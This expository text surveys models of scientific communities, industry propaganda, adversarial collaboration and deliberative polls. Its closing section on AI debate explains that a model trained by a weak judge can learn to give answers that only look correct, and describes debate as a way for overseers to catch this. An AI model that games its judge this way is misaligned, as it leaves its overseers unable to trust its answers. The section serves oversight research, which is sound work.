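Suppose the new treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients, and the truth is 60%. Three doctors each believe with probability 0.6 that it is the better treatment, and each tries it on ten patients. The first doctor has bad luck and cures only four. About one doctor in six would cure four or fewer. The other two cure five each, which favours neither possibility. Four cures and six failures multiply the odds that the treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, which lowers a doctor's probability from 0.6 to 0.4. If the doctors share their results, all three drop to 0.4 and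 abandon the better treatment for good.

Now suppose the first doctor talks only to the second, and the second also talks to the third. The first two drop to 0.4, but the third never hears the bad news and keeps using the new treatment. If she cures six of her next ten patients, the second doctor returns to 0.6 and starts using it again. His results can then persuade the first to do the same. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which each doctor heard from only a few others likewise took longer to agree, but they agreed on the better treatment more often.

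The advantage appears only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. Zollman had assumed that the new treatment works 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round and a new treatment that works 51% of the time, a ring in which each doctor hears from two neighbours beats full communication by less than 2 percentage points. The advantage disappears at 52.5%. In a community of 100 doctors, with Zollman's original 50.1%, full communication leads to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring does so in all of them. But the ring takes an average of 1,977 rounds to get there, while full communication takes 20.

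So in the model, sparse communication helps when data are scarce, that is, when there are few researchers, small batches of data and almost no difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better for researchers to keep testing both treatments for longer, or to demand more data before dropping either. Either approach would prevent a hasty agreement without depriving anyone of information.

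Stubbornness is one way to keep people testing. In a later version of the model, Zollman varied how strongly the doctors held their initial beliefs. A doctor who starts as if she had seen three cures in six patients will lower her estimate of the cure rate from 50% to 33% after three failures in a row. If she starts as if she had seen 500 cures in 1,000 patients, the same failures lower it only to 49.9%. When doctors were very stubborn, full communication became the best arrangement instead of the worst, because nobody gave up too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to be persuaded. But communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity of opinion that lasts for a while and then ends.

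### Moderate and strong confirmation bias

A stubborn doctor in Zollman's model treats good and bad news alike. People with confirmation bias don't, so Gabriel and O'Connor built a version in which doctors tend to ignore results that surprise them. They return to their results in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026). A doctor works out how probable a colleague's result was, given what she already believes. Her chance of accepting it is that probability raised to the power *t*, which measures her bias. If she thought the result had a 5% chance, she accepts it 5% of the time when *t* is 1 and 22% of the time when *t* is 0.5. When *t* is 0, she has no bias and accepts everything. She never rejects her own results.

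Communities with more of this bias agreed on the better treatment more often, for much the same reason as before. A run of bad luck persuades fewer people to give up on the better treatment, so someone goes on testing it until its advantage shows. The benefit is limited in much the same way as that of sparse communication, because the bias always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and made little difference when the treatments were easy to tell apart.

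Gabriel and O'Connor then modelled an absolute bias, in which a doctor discards every result she considers less likely than some fixed threshold. The community often split into two camps that could not learn from each other, and when the threshold was high, fewer doctors ended up with true beliefs. A doctor who accepts one unwelcome result in twenty will change her mind if her colleagues keep producing them, but no number of such results will persuade a doctor who discards them all.

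Deliberately using bias to improve science would be hard, because nobody knows how biased a real field is or how close it is to the point where bias starts to do harm. In the summary of a talk at the London School of Economics, Zollman reports that a community of biased scientists can outperform an otherwise identical unbiased one, but that small changes in the biased community's social structure can take its performance from excellent to abysmal. A funding agency could get much of the benefit by paying a few people to keep testing the unpopular treatment, without needing anyone to ignore evidence.

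### An industry that chooses which results to publicise

In December 1953 the heads of the large American tobacco companies met to decide how to respond to research linking cigarettes to cancer. They set up a committee that promoted research casting doubt on the link, and in 1954 it sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) added such a campaign to Zollman's model. Their scientists behave as his doctors do. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new theory and do no research, but they listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who sees every study and passes on only those that favour the worse option.

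The propagandist never lies and has no influence on the scientists. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 scientists each test a treatment on 10 patients, and it works 55% of the time (if it were the worse option, it would work 45% of the time). On average they see 110 cures and 90 failures, a surplus of 20 cures. But about five of the studies will, by chance, contain more failures than cures, and those five have a combined surplus of about 16 failures. A policy maker who listens to two scientists gets a surplus of about 2 cures from them and 16 failures from the propagandist, so the evidence that reaches him points the wrong way. If he listened to all 20 scientists, the surplus of 20 cures would outweigh the 16 failures, even though he hears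 about the unlucky studies twice. (When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.)

Larger studies are a good defence. If each scientist treated 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand would contain more failures than cures, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to publicise. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because a policy maker has time to listen to only a few, while the propagandist can search all their results for unlucky ones.

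An industry can also pay for its own research and publish only what suits it. This works best if it runs the smallest studies it can get away with. With money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the treatment and leave the industry with nothing to publish.

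Long disagreements among scientists also look less beneficial in this model. When the propagandist has more influence on policy makers than the scientists do, each extra round of debate gives him more studies that are misleading by chance to circulate. The slow, sparsely connected community that is best at finding the truth may then be worse for the public than one that agrees quickly.

Journalists can mislead people in a similar way without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial topics with balance. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one study from each side in every round, repeating an old study if a side has no new one. Policy makers who got all their information from this journalist were slower to accept the better theory. Mill wanted both sides to have advocates of equal talent and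 energy, but reporting an equal number of studies from each side makes lopsided evidence look balanced.

### Partiality about what to test and what to report

In these models, a stubborn doctor who favours one side can still help a community, because her bias affects which question she investigates. A tobacco company also favours one side, but it harms the community because its bias affects which results other people see. Suppose each tests the same treatment on 1,000 patients and gets 550 cures. The doctor may have had bad reasons for running the test, but she reports both the 550 cures and the 450 failures, so her colleagues learn something true. The company reports only the failures.

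The doctor will also change her mind eventually if the results keep going against her. The propagandist argues for his side whatever he believes. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, cites surveys in which most scientists funded by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

Peters argues that values that push scientists towards a predetermined conclusion can make a group more reliable, even when they distort its members' thinking. The models support this only if the scientists report what they find, and a scientist who badly wants her theory to be true may not. She can leave a disappointing experiment unpublished, telling herself that something must have gone wrong with it.

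A 1977 experiment by Mahoney, which MacCoun reviews, suggests that the helpful and harmful kinds of bias occur together. Mahoney asked experts in behaviour modification to review versions of a manuscript that described the same methods but reported different results. The experts rated the methods more highly, and were more likely to recommend publication, when the results supported their views. If journals followed their advice, readers would see a selection of studies much like the propagandist's. But the manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not intended, and the reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it.

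An editor could try to use hostile reviewers to find errors without letting them block results they dislike. One way is to have them judge a study's plan before anyone knows the results.

### Criticism and what the models omit

The reviewers who caught the mistake did something that nobody in Zollman's model can do. His doctors exchange numbers, but they never ask each other how they got them or what they mean. Many philosophers consider such criticism essential to science. Helen Longino, for example, argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, because people rarely notice their own assumptions, while someone who doesn't share them may see them at once. She sets four conditions for a community's criticism to work:

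- There are recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- The community responds to criticism, so that over time its beliefs change as a result.
- Critics and the people they criticise share some public standards that both can appeal to.
- Intellectual authority is roughly equal, so that a view doesn't prevail because its supporters have more power. Differences in expertise can still count.

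The history of ulcers illustrates the first two conditions. Lykoudis had nowhere to publish. Freedberg and Barron did publish a warning that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper, but as Radomski and colleagues point out, the warning had little effect. A tobacco company that keeps circulating a study after others have explained its flaws takes advantage of the first condition and violates the second.

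Radomski and colleagues also point to criticism among scientists as a reason not to apply Zollman's result to real science. If a mistaken study reaches everyone, more people may believe it, but more people can also spot the mistake. They say that rejecting a good theory usually leads to a controversy in which some scientists go on defending it. They doubt that historians will easily find a case in which too much communication led a whole field to drop the better theory.

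Frey and Šešelja built a version of the models in which scientists also criticise one another, and found that communities no longer had to choose between speed and reliability. But they assumed that criticism always points towards the truth. Real criticism sometimes doesn't, especially if critics are as biased as the argumentative theory suggests.

How serious the omission is depends on the kind of mistake. Palmer had used the wrong stain, and a colleague could have shown him why it mattered. The doctor who cured four patients out of ten was unlucky. Her study had no flaw for an argument to reveal, so only more data could correct her, and someone had to be willing to collect them. Zollman's model is therefore most useful for errors of chance. When an error lies in the method or interpretation, Longino's conditions are a better guide to whether a community will find it.

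### A test designed by opponents

Scientists who disagree often criticise each other's experiments after seeing the results, when they can easily find a reason to dismiss them. In an adversarial collaboration, the defenders of rival theories design an experiment together and agree in advance which results would count against each theory.

One such project compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when information about it spreads widely through the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly towards the back of the brain. In 2023 Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan of the experiment as *An adversarial collaboration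 protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Their colleagues included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the workspace theory, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who defended integrated information theory.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature* under the title *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few rare targets. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where brain activity occurs but blurs its timing. They measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, a method that tracks timing much better. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

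Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data, in at least two laboratories for each method. They used a third of the data to settle the details of the analysis and tested the predictions on the rest. The table shows the predictions and the main results.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what someone is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas showed the type of picture, but the prefrontal cortex mostly did not show which way it faced |
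| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the picture is visible | In the prefrontal cortex, a short burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was visible; the prefrontal cortex generally showed no second burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back of the brain, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | No sustained synchrony within the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

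For example, a computer program using the electrode recordings from the back of the brain could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time, for about as long as the picture was visible. With recordings from the prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70% of the time, and for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Guessing would have been right half the time.

Each theory got something right and failed a prediction that its own supporters had approved. The missing second burst is hard for workspace theorists to explain away. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and other areas responded when the pictures disappeared, so the equipment was evidently sensitive enough. The missing synchrony is an equally serious problem for integrated information theory, which holds that the connections within a network determine what someone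 experiences.

### Whether opponents change their minds

The consortium did not declare a winner, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had expected something like this. The experiment tested where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain, since nobody can yet test the mathematical core of either theory directly. A theorist can therefore give up a claim about location or timing and keep the rest of the theory. The two sides had also agreed beforehand that the first prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, so a failure there would have counted little against it.

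On the other hand, Dehaene, Koch and Tononi all coauthored the paper that reported the failures. They apparently agree on what the results were, though they may disagree about what they mean. That is progress in a field where, as Ferrante and colleagues note, a study's support for a theory often depends on the methods its authors chose.

People who keep their opinion after such a test may still have taken the evidence seriously. Suppose a result is three times as likely if a theory is false as if it is true. A bystander who gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should now give it 25%. A supporter who was 95% sure should still be 86% sure. Both have responded correctly to the same result, but only the bystander now thinks the theory is probably false. It would take three such results to bring the supporter down to about 41%.

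Mill expected the benefit of argument to go to bystanders, and the same may be true here. But the wider field did not calm down. In September 2023, a few months after the group first presented its findings, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

Unusually, the project let the opponents choose the questions, which gave each side an incentive to rule out tests that its rival could pass too easily. Neutral investigators then produced the answers, so neither side could select which results to report. This arrangement uses the kind of partiality that helps in the models and guards against the kind that harms. But it tests only theories whose defenders take part, a limitation that neutral researchers would not necessarily share. If ulcer researchers in the 1940s had tested the acid theory against the stress theory in this way, they might have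 learned nothing about bacteria, even from an excellent experiment.

Opponents continue to work together on such tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. To find out whether these projects change minds, someone could ask researchers inside and outside them how confident they are in each theory, before the results come out and again a few years later.

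## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Voters who disagree about taxes or abortion usually can't run another experiment, as scientists can, but they can discuss the question and then vote. Epistemic democracy is the view that inclusive discussion followed by a vote tends to produce better as well as fairer decisions. It assumes that political questions have better and worse answers, even if nobody can be certain which is which.

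### Landemore's argument

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has defended an ambitious version of this view. Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to count many votes, and she adds a reason to let many people talk first. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes her argument at length in order to attack it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the next few decades.
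2. So nobody can pick, in advance, the small group of people whose knowledge will suit those problems.
3. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of ways of understanding the world, which Landemore calls cognitive diversity.
4. Cognitive diversity matters more to a group's success at solving problems than the ability of its individual members.
5. Inclusive discussion followed by majority rule should therefore do better than rule by a few, even if the few are very able.

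The first two steps are plausible. A parliament of brilliant economists chosen in 2019, for example, would have had to deal with a pandemic a year later. The fourth step is much more surprising, and Landemore supports it mainly with a mathematical result. She also draws practical conclusions from the argument, including that randomly selected representatives should replace elected ones.

### Whether diversity beats ability

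The result comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They ran a simulation and then proved a theorem that was supposed to explain its outcome.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with its own value, and the task is to find the highest value. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. The solver (3, 11, 7) checks the point 3 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 11 places ahead, then 7, then 3 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such solvers. Hong and Page found that a team of ten randomly picked solvers did better than a team of the ten best individual solvers. Their explanation was that the best solvers resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

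One of Romaniega's examples, retold here as a story, shows how the theorem works. A speech has four drafts, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Dana can turn the first draft into the second and the third into the fourth. Eli can only turn the second into the third, and Fay can only turn the first into the second. Starting from a random draft, Dana averages 75 points and the other two about 69 each, so Dana is the best editor. But if she starts with the first draft, she gets stuck at the second, and adding more editors with the same abilities wouldn't help. With Eli's help, she reaches the fourth from any starting point.

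The theorem assumes that everyone agrees which drafts are better, that nobody ever makes a draft worse, and that somebody can improve any draft except the best. It also assumes that the best editor sometimes fails when working alone, and that adding exact copies of an editor achieves nothing.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion. If the whole group always succeeds and its best member alone sometimes fails, the group must do better than copies of that member. To show how copies enter the comparison, she uses six solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw picks a solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. An employer's job applicants are not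 copies of one another. Ten people told to paint a house would divide up the walls, while ten copies of a program would all paint the same one.

Romaniega adds that under these assumptions a large enough random team always finds the best answer and agrees on it unanimously, so a parliament that is still divided after debate doesn't meet them. He also proves a rival theorem, which assumes that members can undo each other's work and that no member has copies. Under those assumptions, the able group beats the diverse one. The rival theorem shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of assumptions, though he doesn't claim that it describes society any better.

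Thompson's objection to the simulation is less convincing. She reproduced its result but argued that the random team succeeded because of randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions at which two lists differ. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Romaniega mentions replies by Kuehn and Singer. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer replies that the measure is poor because it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though both use the same steps. A team made up of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on through (10, 1, 2) gets the top score even though its members use only ten different steps among them.

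Thompson's two example teams support Singer. Her ten best solvers use 10 different steps between them, while her ten random solvers use 19 of the possible 20. A team stops only when none of its steps leads to a higher point, so the random team has to reach a point higher than 19 others, and the best team only one higher than 10 others. The highest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 100 is about 95 on average, and the highest of 11 is about 92. So variety probably does explain the random team's success, if variety means having more steps to try.

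Few real problems resemble the circle of random numbers in Hong and Page's model, where a good point gives no clue about its neighbours. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups are more varied than groups of experts only under certain conditions, such as when the problem is irregular enough and there are many possible methods. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, the best performers can do better than random groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

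Landemore's fourth step therefore lacks the proof she claimed for it. It has some experimental support, since groups did better on the four-card problem and at choosing a pilot when their members started with different wrong answers. But everyone in those groups wanted the same thing. In politics, people often disagree about which draft is better as well as how to improve it.

### How a deliberative poll works

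Researchers can also test Landemore's claim by bringing ordinary citizens together to discuss politics. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a standard procedure for this, the deliberative poll. He and his colleagues describe it in Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and ask its members for their opinions, as in an ordinary poll.
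2. A committee whose members hold opposing views checks a written briefing, which gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups to which the organisers assign them at random. Trained moderators make sure that the arguments on both sides come up, and keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
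5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers the same questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

Deliberative polls are meant to give people a reason to think about politics. A voter among millions has little to gain from studying trade policy, but in a group of thirteen that person may have to defend an opinion the same afternoon. The groups don't vote or try to agree, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority. Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, typically meet over several weekends and end with a collective recommendation.

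### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three of them stayed to the end. Another 844 formed the control group. In groups of about 13, the participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, because most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer. The table shows average support for six of these, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

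| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
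| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count the narrowing on 20 of these as significant compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed. Their count includes the trade agreement, where both parties ended up in favour but the gap did not shrink significantly. Some of the changes were very large. Support for the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats, and support for the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62% among Republicans.

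People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would be expected even without discussion, because someone who starts at 10 can't move any further out, and some people had probably chosen 10 on a whim and would have chosen 8 on another day. But the same is true of the control group, and the participants moved significantly more than it did, so the discussions must have contributed.

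The participants also came to dislike their opponents less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats from about 20 to 35. The control group's feelings didn't change.

A slanted briefing could have produced changes of this size. Participants became more liberal on average in four of the five areas, and Republicans moved further than Democrats on all five polarised immigration proposals. But on the economy participants moved to the right, partly because Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs. A briefing slanted towards one party throughout wouldn't explain both shifts, though each part could have its own slant.

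### What lasted

Most of the changes in opinion faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved much of the way back, and the remaining difference disappeared in comparison with the control group.

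Fishkin and colleagues say that this fading doesn't matter for a public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. A government could reasonably act on such advice. But the fading makes it harder to treat the changes in opinion as evidence of better reasoning. Participants may have forgotten good arguments after returning to their usual friends and news sources. Or they may have changed their answers over the weekend out of sympathy for the other people in the room, and the effect wore off after everyone went home.

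Other differences lasted longer. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. There was little selective dropout, and the difference remained when the researchers predicted each participant's vote from their answers before the weekend. The predictions were accurate for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those whose policy views were slightly left of centre. An unmeasured difference between the two groups could still explain some of the gap.

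Fishkin and colleagues prefer the explanation that the weekend made people more engaged with politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing. They also seem to have kept learning about politics on their own. When asked which party controlled each house of Congress, they did no better immediately after the weekend but significantly better ten months later.

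These findings seem to conflict with *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), in which the political scientist Diana Mutz found that Americans who often talked about politics with people they disagreed with were less likely to take part in politics. If both findings are right, the setting may explain the difference, since Mutz studied everyday conversation. Someone who argues with a brother-in-law at dinner may avoid politics to keep the peace, while strangers in a moderated group have no relationship to protect. Mutz also compared people who had ended up in different social circles, so other differences between them may have affected how active they were.

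*Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, published in Persuasion by people involved in America in One Room, reports that later projects on climate change and democratic reform also reduced polarisation, and that the climate project affected how participants voted a year afterwards. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes follow-up surveys of more than 400 young voters who took part in a poll in July 2024. The surveys will help show whether the lasting effects depended on the unusual election of 2020.

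### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Discussion can also drive people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, tested this in 2005 and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They screened the volunteers to make sure they were typical of their city, and put them into ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether it should allow civil unions for same-sex couples, and whether employers should practise affirmative action.

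Participants gave their opinions privately before and after their group tried to reach a joint decision. The groups from Boulder became more liberal on all three questions, and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Psychologists have long known of this pattern, which Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation.

He gives two reasons for it. First, a like-minded group has an unbalanced supply of arguments. Suppose that six people favour a treaty, and each knows two reasons for it that the others don't. After a thorough discussion, each knows twelve reasons for the treaty and none against. If three of them had opposed it, with two reasons each, everyone would have heard six reasons on each side. The second reason is social comparison. People who like to think of themselves as firmly on their group's side discover that others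 are firmer, and take a firmer position themselves to keep up.

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and Landemore (2012) use the argumentative theory to explain results like the one in Colorado. They argue that when everyone agrees, nobody looks for flaws in the arguments. They point out that nearly all the studies Sunstein cites involve people who shared a view at the start, and that groups whose members disagree tend to become less extreme.

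Mercier and Landemore go further and define deliberation as weighing arguments for at least two opinions, so a like-minded group isn't deliberating at all. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that political discussion usually makes people more partisan, and that its defenders can excuse every failure by saying that the people involved weren't deliberating properly. His criticism would be fair if defenders applied the definition only after seeing the results. But Mercier and Landemore suggest that a group can check beforehand by taking a preliminary vote. If everyone agrees, the group can either skip the discussion or appoint a devil's advocate.

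### Which features made the difference

Unlike the Colorado groups, the Dallas groups contained opponents. But Dallas also had a balanced briefing, trained moderators, competing experts and much more time, while the Colorado groups had to seek a joint decision. Comparing the two events can't show which of these differences mattered.

A few studies separate some of them. Fishkin and colleagues cite two in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion does most of the work. Mercier and Landemore note a complication. People who know they will have to discuss a briefing probably read it more carefully, so the two parts of the treatment may depend on each other. (Fishkin and colleagues also fear that information alone will backfire and harden partisans' views, but the survey experiments by Guess and Coppock found no sign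 of this.)

Mercier and Landemore also describe a Danish study by Hansen that comes closer to isolating the effect of having opponents present. Participants in a deliberative poll learned more facts supporting their initial position when they discussed the issue with family and friends, but more facts supporting the other side during the poll's weekend meeting.

Moderation may help even when no opponents are present. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä gave groups of like-minded people a moderator and rules for fair discussion, and these groups did not become more extreme. Discussion among like-minded people therefore doesn't always polarise them, but it seems to when nothing else in the procedure brings in the other side.

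Random assignment brings opponents together on the main disagreements but can miss smaller ones. If two views are equally common, a random group of 13 will include at least three supporters of each about 98% of the time. A view that only one person in ten holds will be missing from about a quarter of the groups, which then depend on the briefing and the experts to present it. This gives the organisers a good deal of power, because they decide which arguments to include. Giving each side equal space can also make lopsided evidence look even, as in the model of the balanced journalist.

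### Whether the new opinions were better

When the two Colorado cities moved apart on the same question, at least one of them must have moved away from the right answer, if there was one. But when two parties move closer together, as they did in Dallas, they haven't necessarily moved closer to the right answer. Suppose the best level of support for a proposal is 8 out of 10. If Democrats go from 7 to 5 and Republicans from 3 to 4, the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1, but their average distance from the best answer grows from 3 points to 3.5. Less polarisation therefore doesn't show that opinions have become more accurate, though it may be valuable for other reasons.

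Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 raises the same difficulty. Over five weekends, 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a judge, considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women whom the ban had affected. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, though many favoured a time limit. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

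The similar percentages suggest that the assembly members' views hadn't moved far from the public's, and the assembly probably helped politicians to face a question they had long avoided. But the percentages don't prove that the assembly worked, as is sometimes claimed, because a majority of the public can be wrong too, and the assembly's recommendation may have influenced the vote. People who think abortion is gravely wrong will think the assembly and the public both made a mistake, while others will think both decided correctly, and the votes can't show who is right.

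Parts of the question were factual, such as how risky particular medical conditions are in pregnancy or how many Irish women travelled abroad for abortions. An assembly can make its members more accurate about these facts, and testing them before and after would show whether it had. Mercier and Landemore describe a laboratory example in which people estimated the leading causes of death in the United States. Groups of three did better than individuals, and nearly a third of the groups did better than their best member.

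For political questions with no agreed answer, Mercier and Landemore rely on the judgement of observers, who generally think participants in citizens' forums end up better informed and reach convincing conclusions. This is weak evidence, because observers may find a conclusion convincing when they already believed it, and the people who attend such events tend to like them. Mercier and Landemore acknowledge that comparisons with people who only read the briefing show that discussion changes opinions, not that it improves them. They think improvement is likely because deliberating groups do well on questions with known answers. That inference is reasonable for factual political questions but much less secure for moral ones.

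A policy opinion usually combines values with factual beliefs. Suppose a Democrat supports a $15 minimum wage as long as it costs fewer than 2% of low-paid workers their jobs. She arrives at the deliberative poll in Dallas thinking it would cost 1%, leaves thinking it would cost 3%, and now opposes it. Her values haven't changed, so her opinion has improved only if 3% is closer to the truth than 1%. The questionnaire would record the same change if the 3% figure came from a bad study.

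Organisers could check this by asking participants to predict the effects of policies about to be introduced, such as a state's new minimum wage. They could ask before and after the weekend, put the same questions to the control group and to people who had only read the briefing, and compare the answers with what happened a few years later. Sceptics such as Brennan and defenders such as Fishkin and Landemore could agree on the questions in advance, as the consciousness researchers did.

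## Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

Citizens at a deliberative poll have to choose between experts who know more than they do. People who train AI models face a similar problem. In a common training method, a judge (a person or another model) rates the model's answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the judge can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the model learns to produce both kinds.

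Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that a second AI system should argue against the first. Their procedure, AI debate, works like this:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

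Once the systems are trained, people can ask them for an answer without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues hope the systems will have learned to answer honestly, because in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as a claim to test, and it may hold for only some subjects.

### From a long claim to one checkable step

A debate about a complicated question can be short because the debaters follow only one line of argument. Suppose one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that claim and ignore other considerations, such as the beaches, because a debater with a stronger argument about them would have used it. Two people planning a trip together could learn from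 each other as they talked, but a debater who gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii loses.

A debate about counting illustrates the method. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test all 64.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says 11 from 1 to 32, which is right, and 8 from 33 to 64, where there are only 7.
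2. Her opponent, Bob, points to the second half. Alice claims 4 primes from 33 to 48, which is right, and 4 from 49 to 64, where there are 3.
3. Bob points to 49–64. Alice claims 1 from 49 to 56, which is right, and 3 from 57 to 64, where there are 2.
4. Bob points to 57–64. Alice claims 2 from 57 to 60, where there is 1, and 1 from 61 to 64, which is right.
5. Bob points to 57–60. Alice claims 1 in 57–58, where there are none, and 1 in 59–60, which is right.
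6. Bob points to 57–58. Alice has to name the prime and says 57. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Bob wins.

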